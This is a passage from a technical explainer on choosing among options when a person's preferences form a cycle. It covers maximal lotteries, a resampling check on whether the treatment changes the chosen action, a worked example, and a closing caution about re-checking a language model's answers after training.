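| She stands by the cycle, and her reason predicts new choices | Follow her choice from each menu | Ask her | No single ranking to plan with |
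| People disagree, and the system must act alone | Use a maximal lottery or offer several answers | 41% A, 18% B, 41% C | Shares don't match the population |

When the person stands by her cyclic preferences, a system choosing between A and C should choose C. It should also refuse to pay for an option it could have kept for free, because acting on each preference in turn would expose it to a money pump.

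The evidence will often leave two or three rows open. The analyst can then check whether the choice between them matters:

1. List the sets of options the system is likely to face.
2. Find the chosen action in each set under every treatment that the evidence hasn't ruled out.
3. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the data, to see whether sampling error changes the action more often than the treatment does.

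Suppose the system can also choose D, and the person prefers D to each of A, B and C with a strength of 1.0. The projection gives D a score of 0.75 and the others scores below zero. The swaps index and the transitive core rank D first, and the maximal lottery always selects it. A, B and C still form a cycle, but discarding the cyclic component does not change the choice.

If only A and C are available, the projection picks A but the direct comparison favours C. This disagreement gives the analyst a reason to repeat the comparison or ask the person about it. If the system must pick one of the three options before anyone can ask, A is the most cautious choice, because its worst loss is 60% to 40%, while B and C each lose one comparison by 73% to 27%.

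The check covers only the options on the list. A language model in training keeps producing new answers, and Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in the model's output. The analyst should therefore repeat the check on answers from the trained model, using new comparisons between them.
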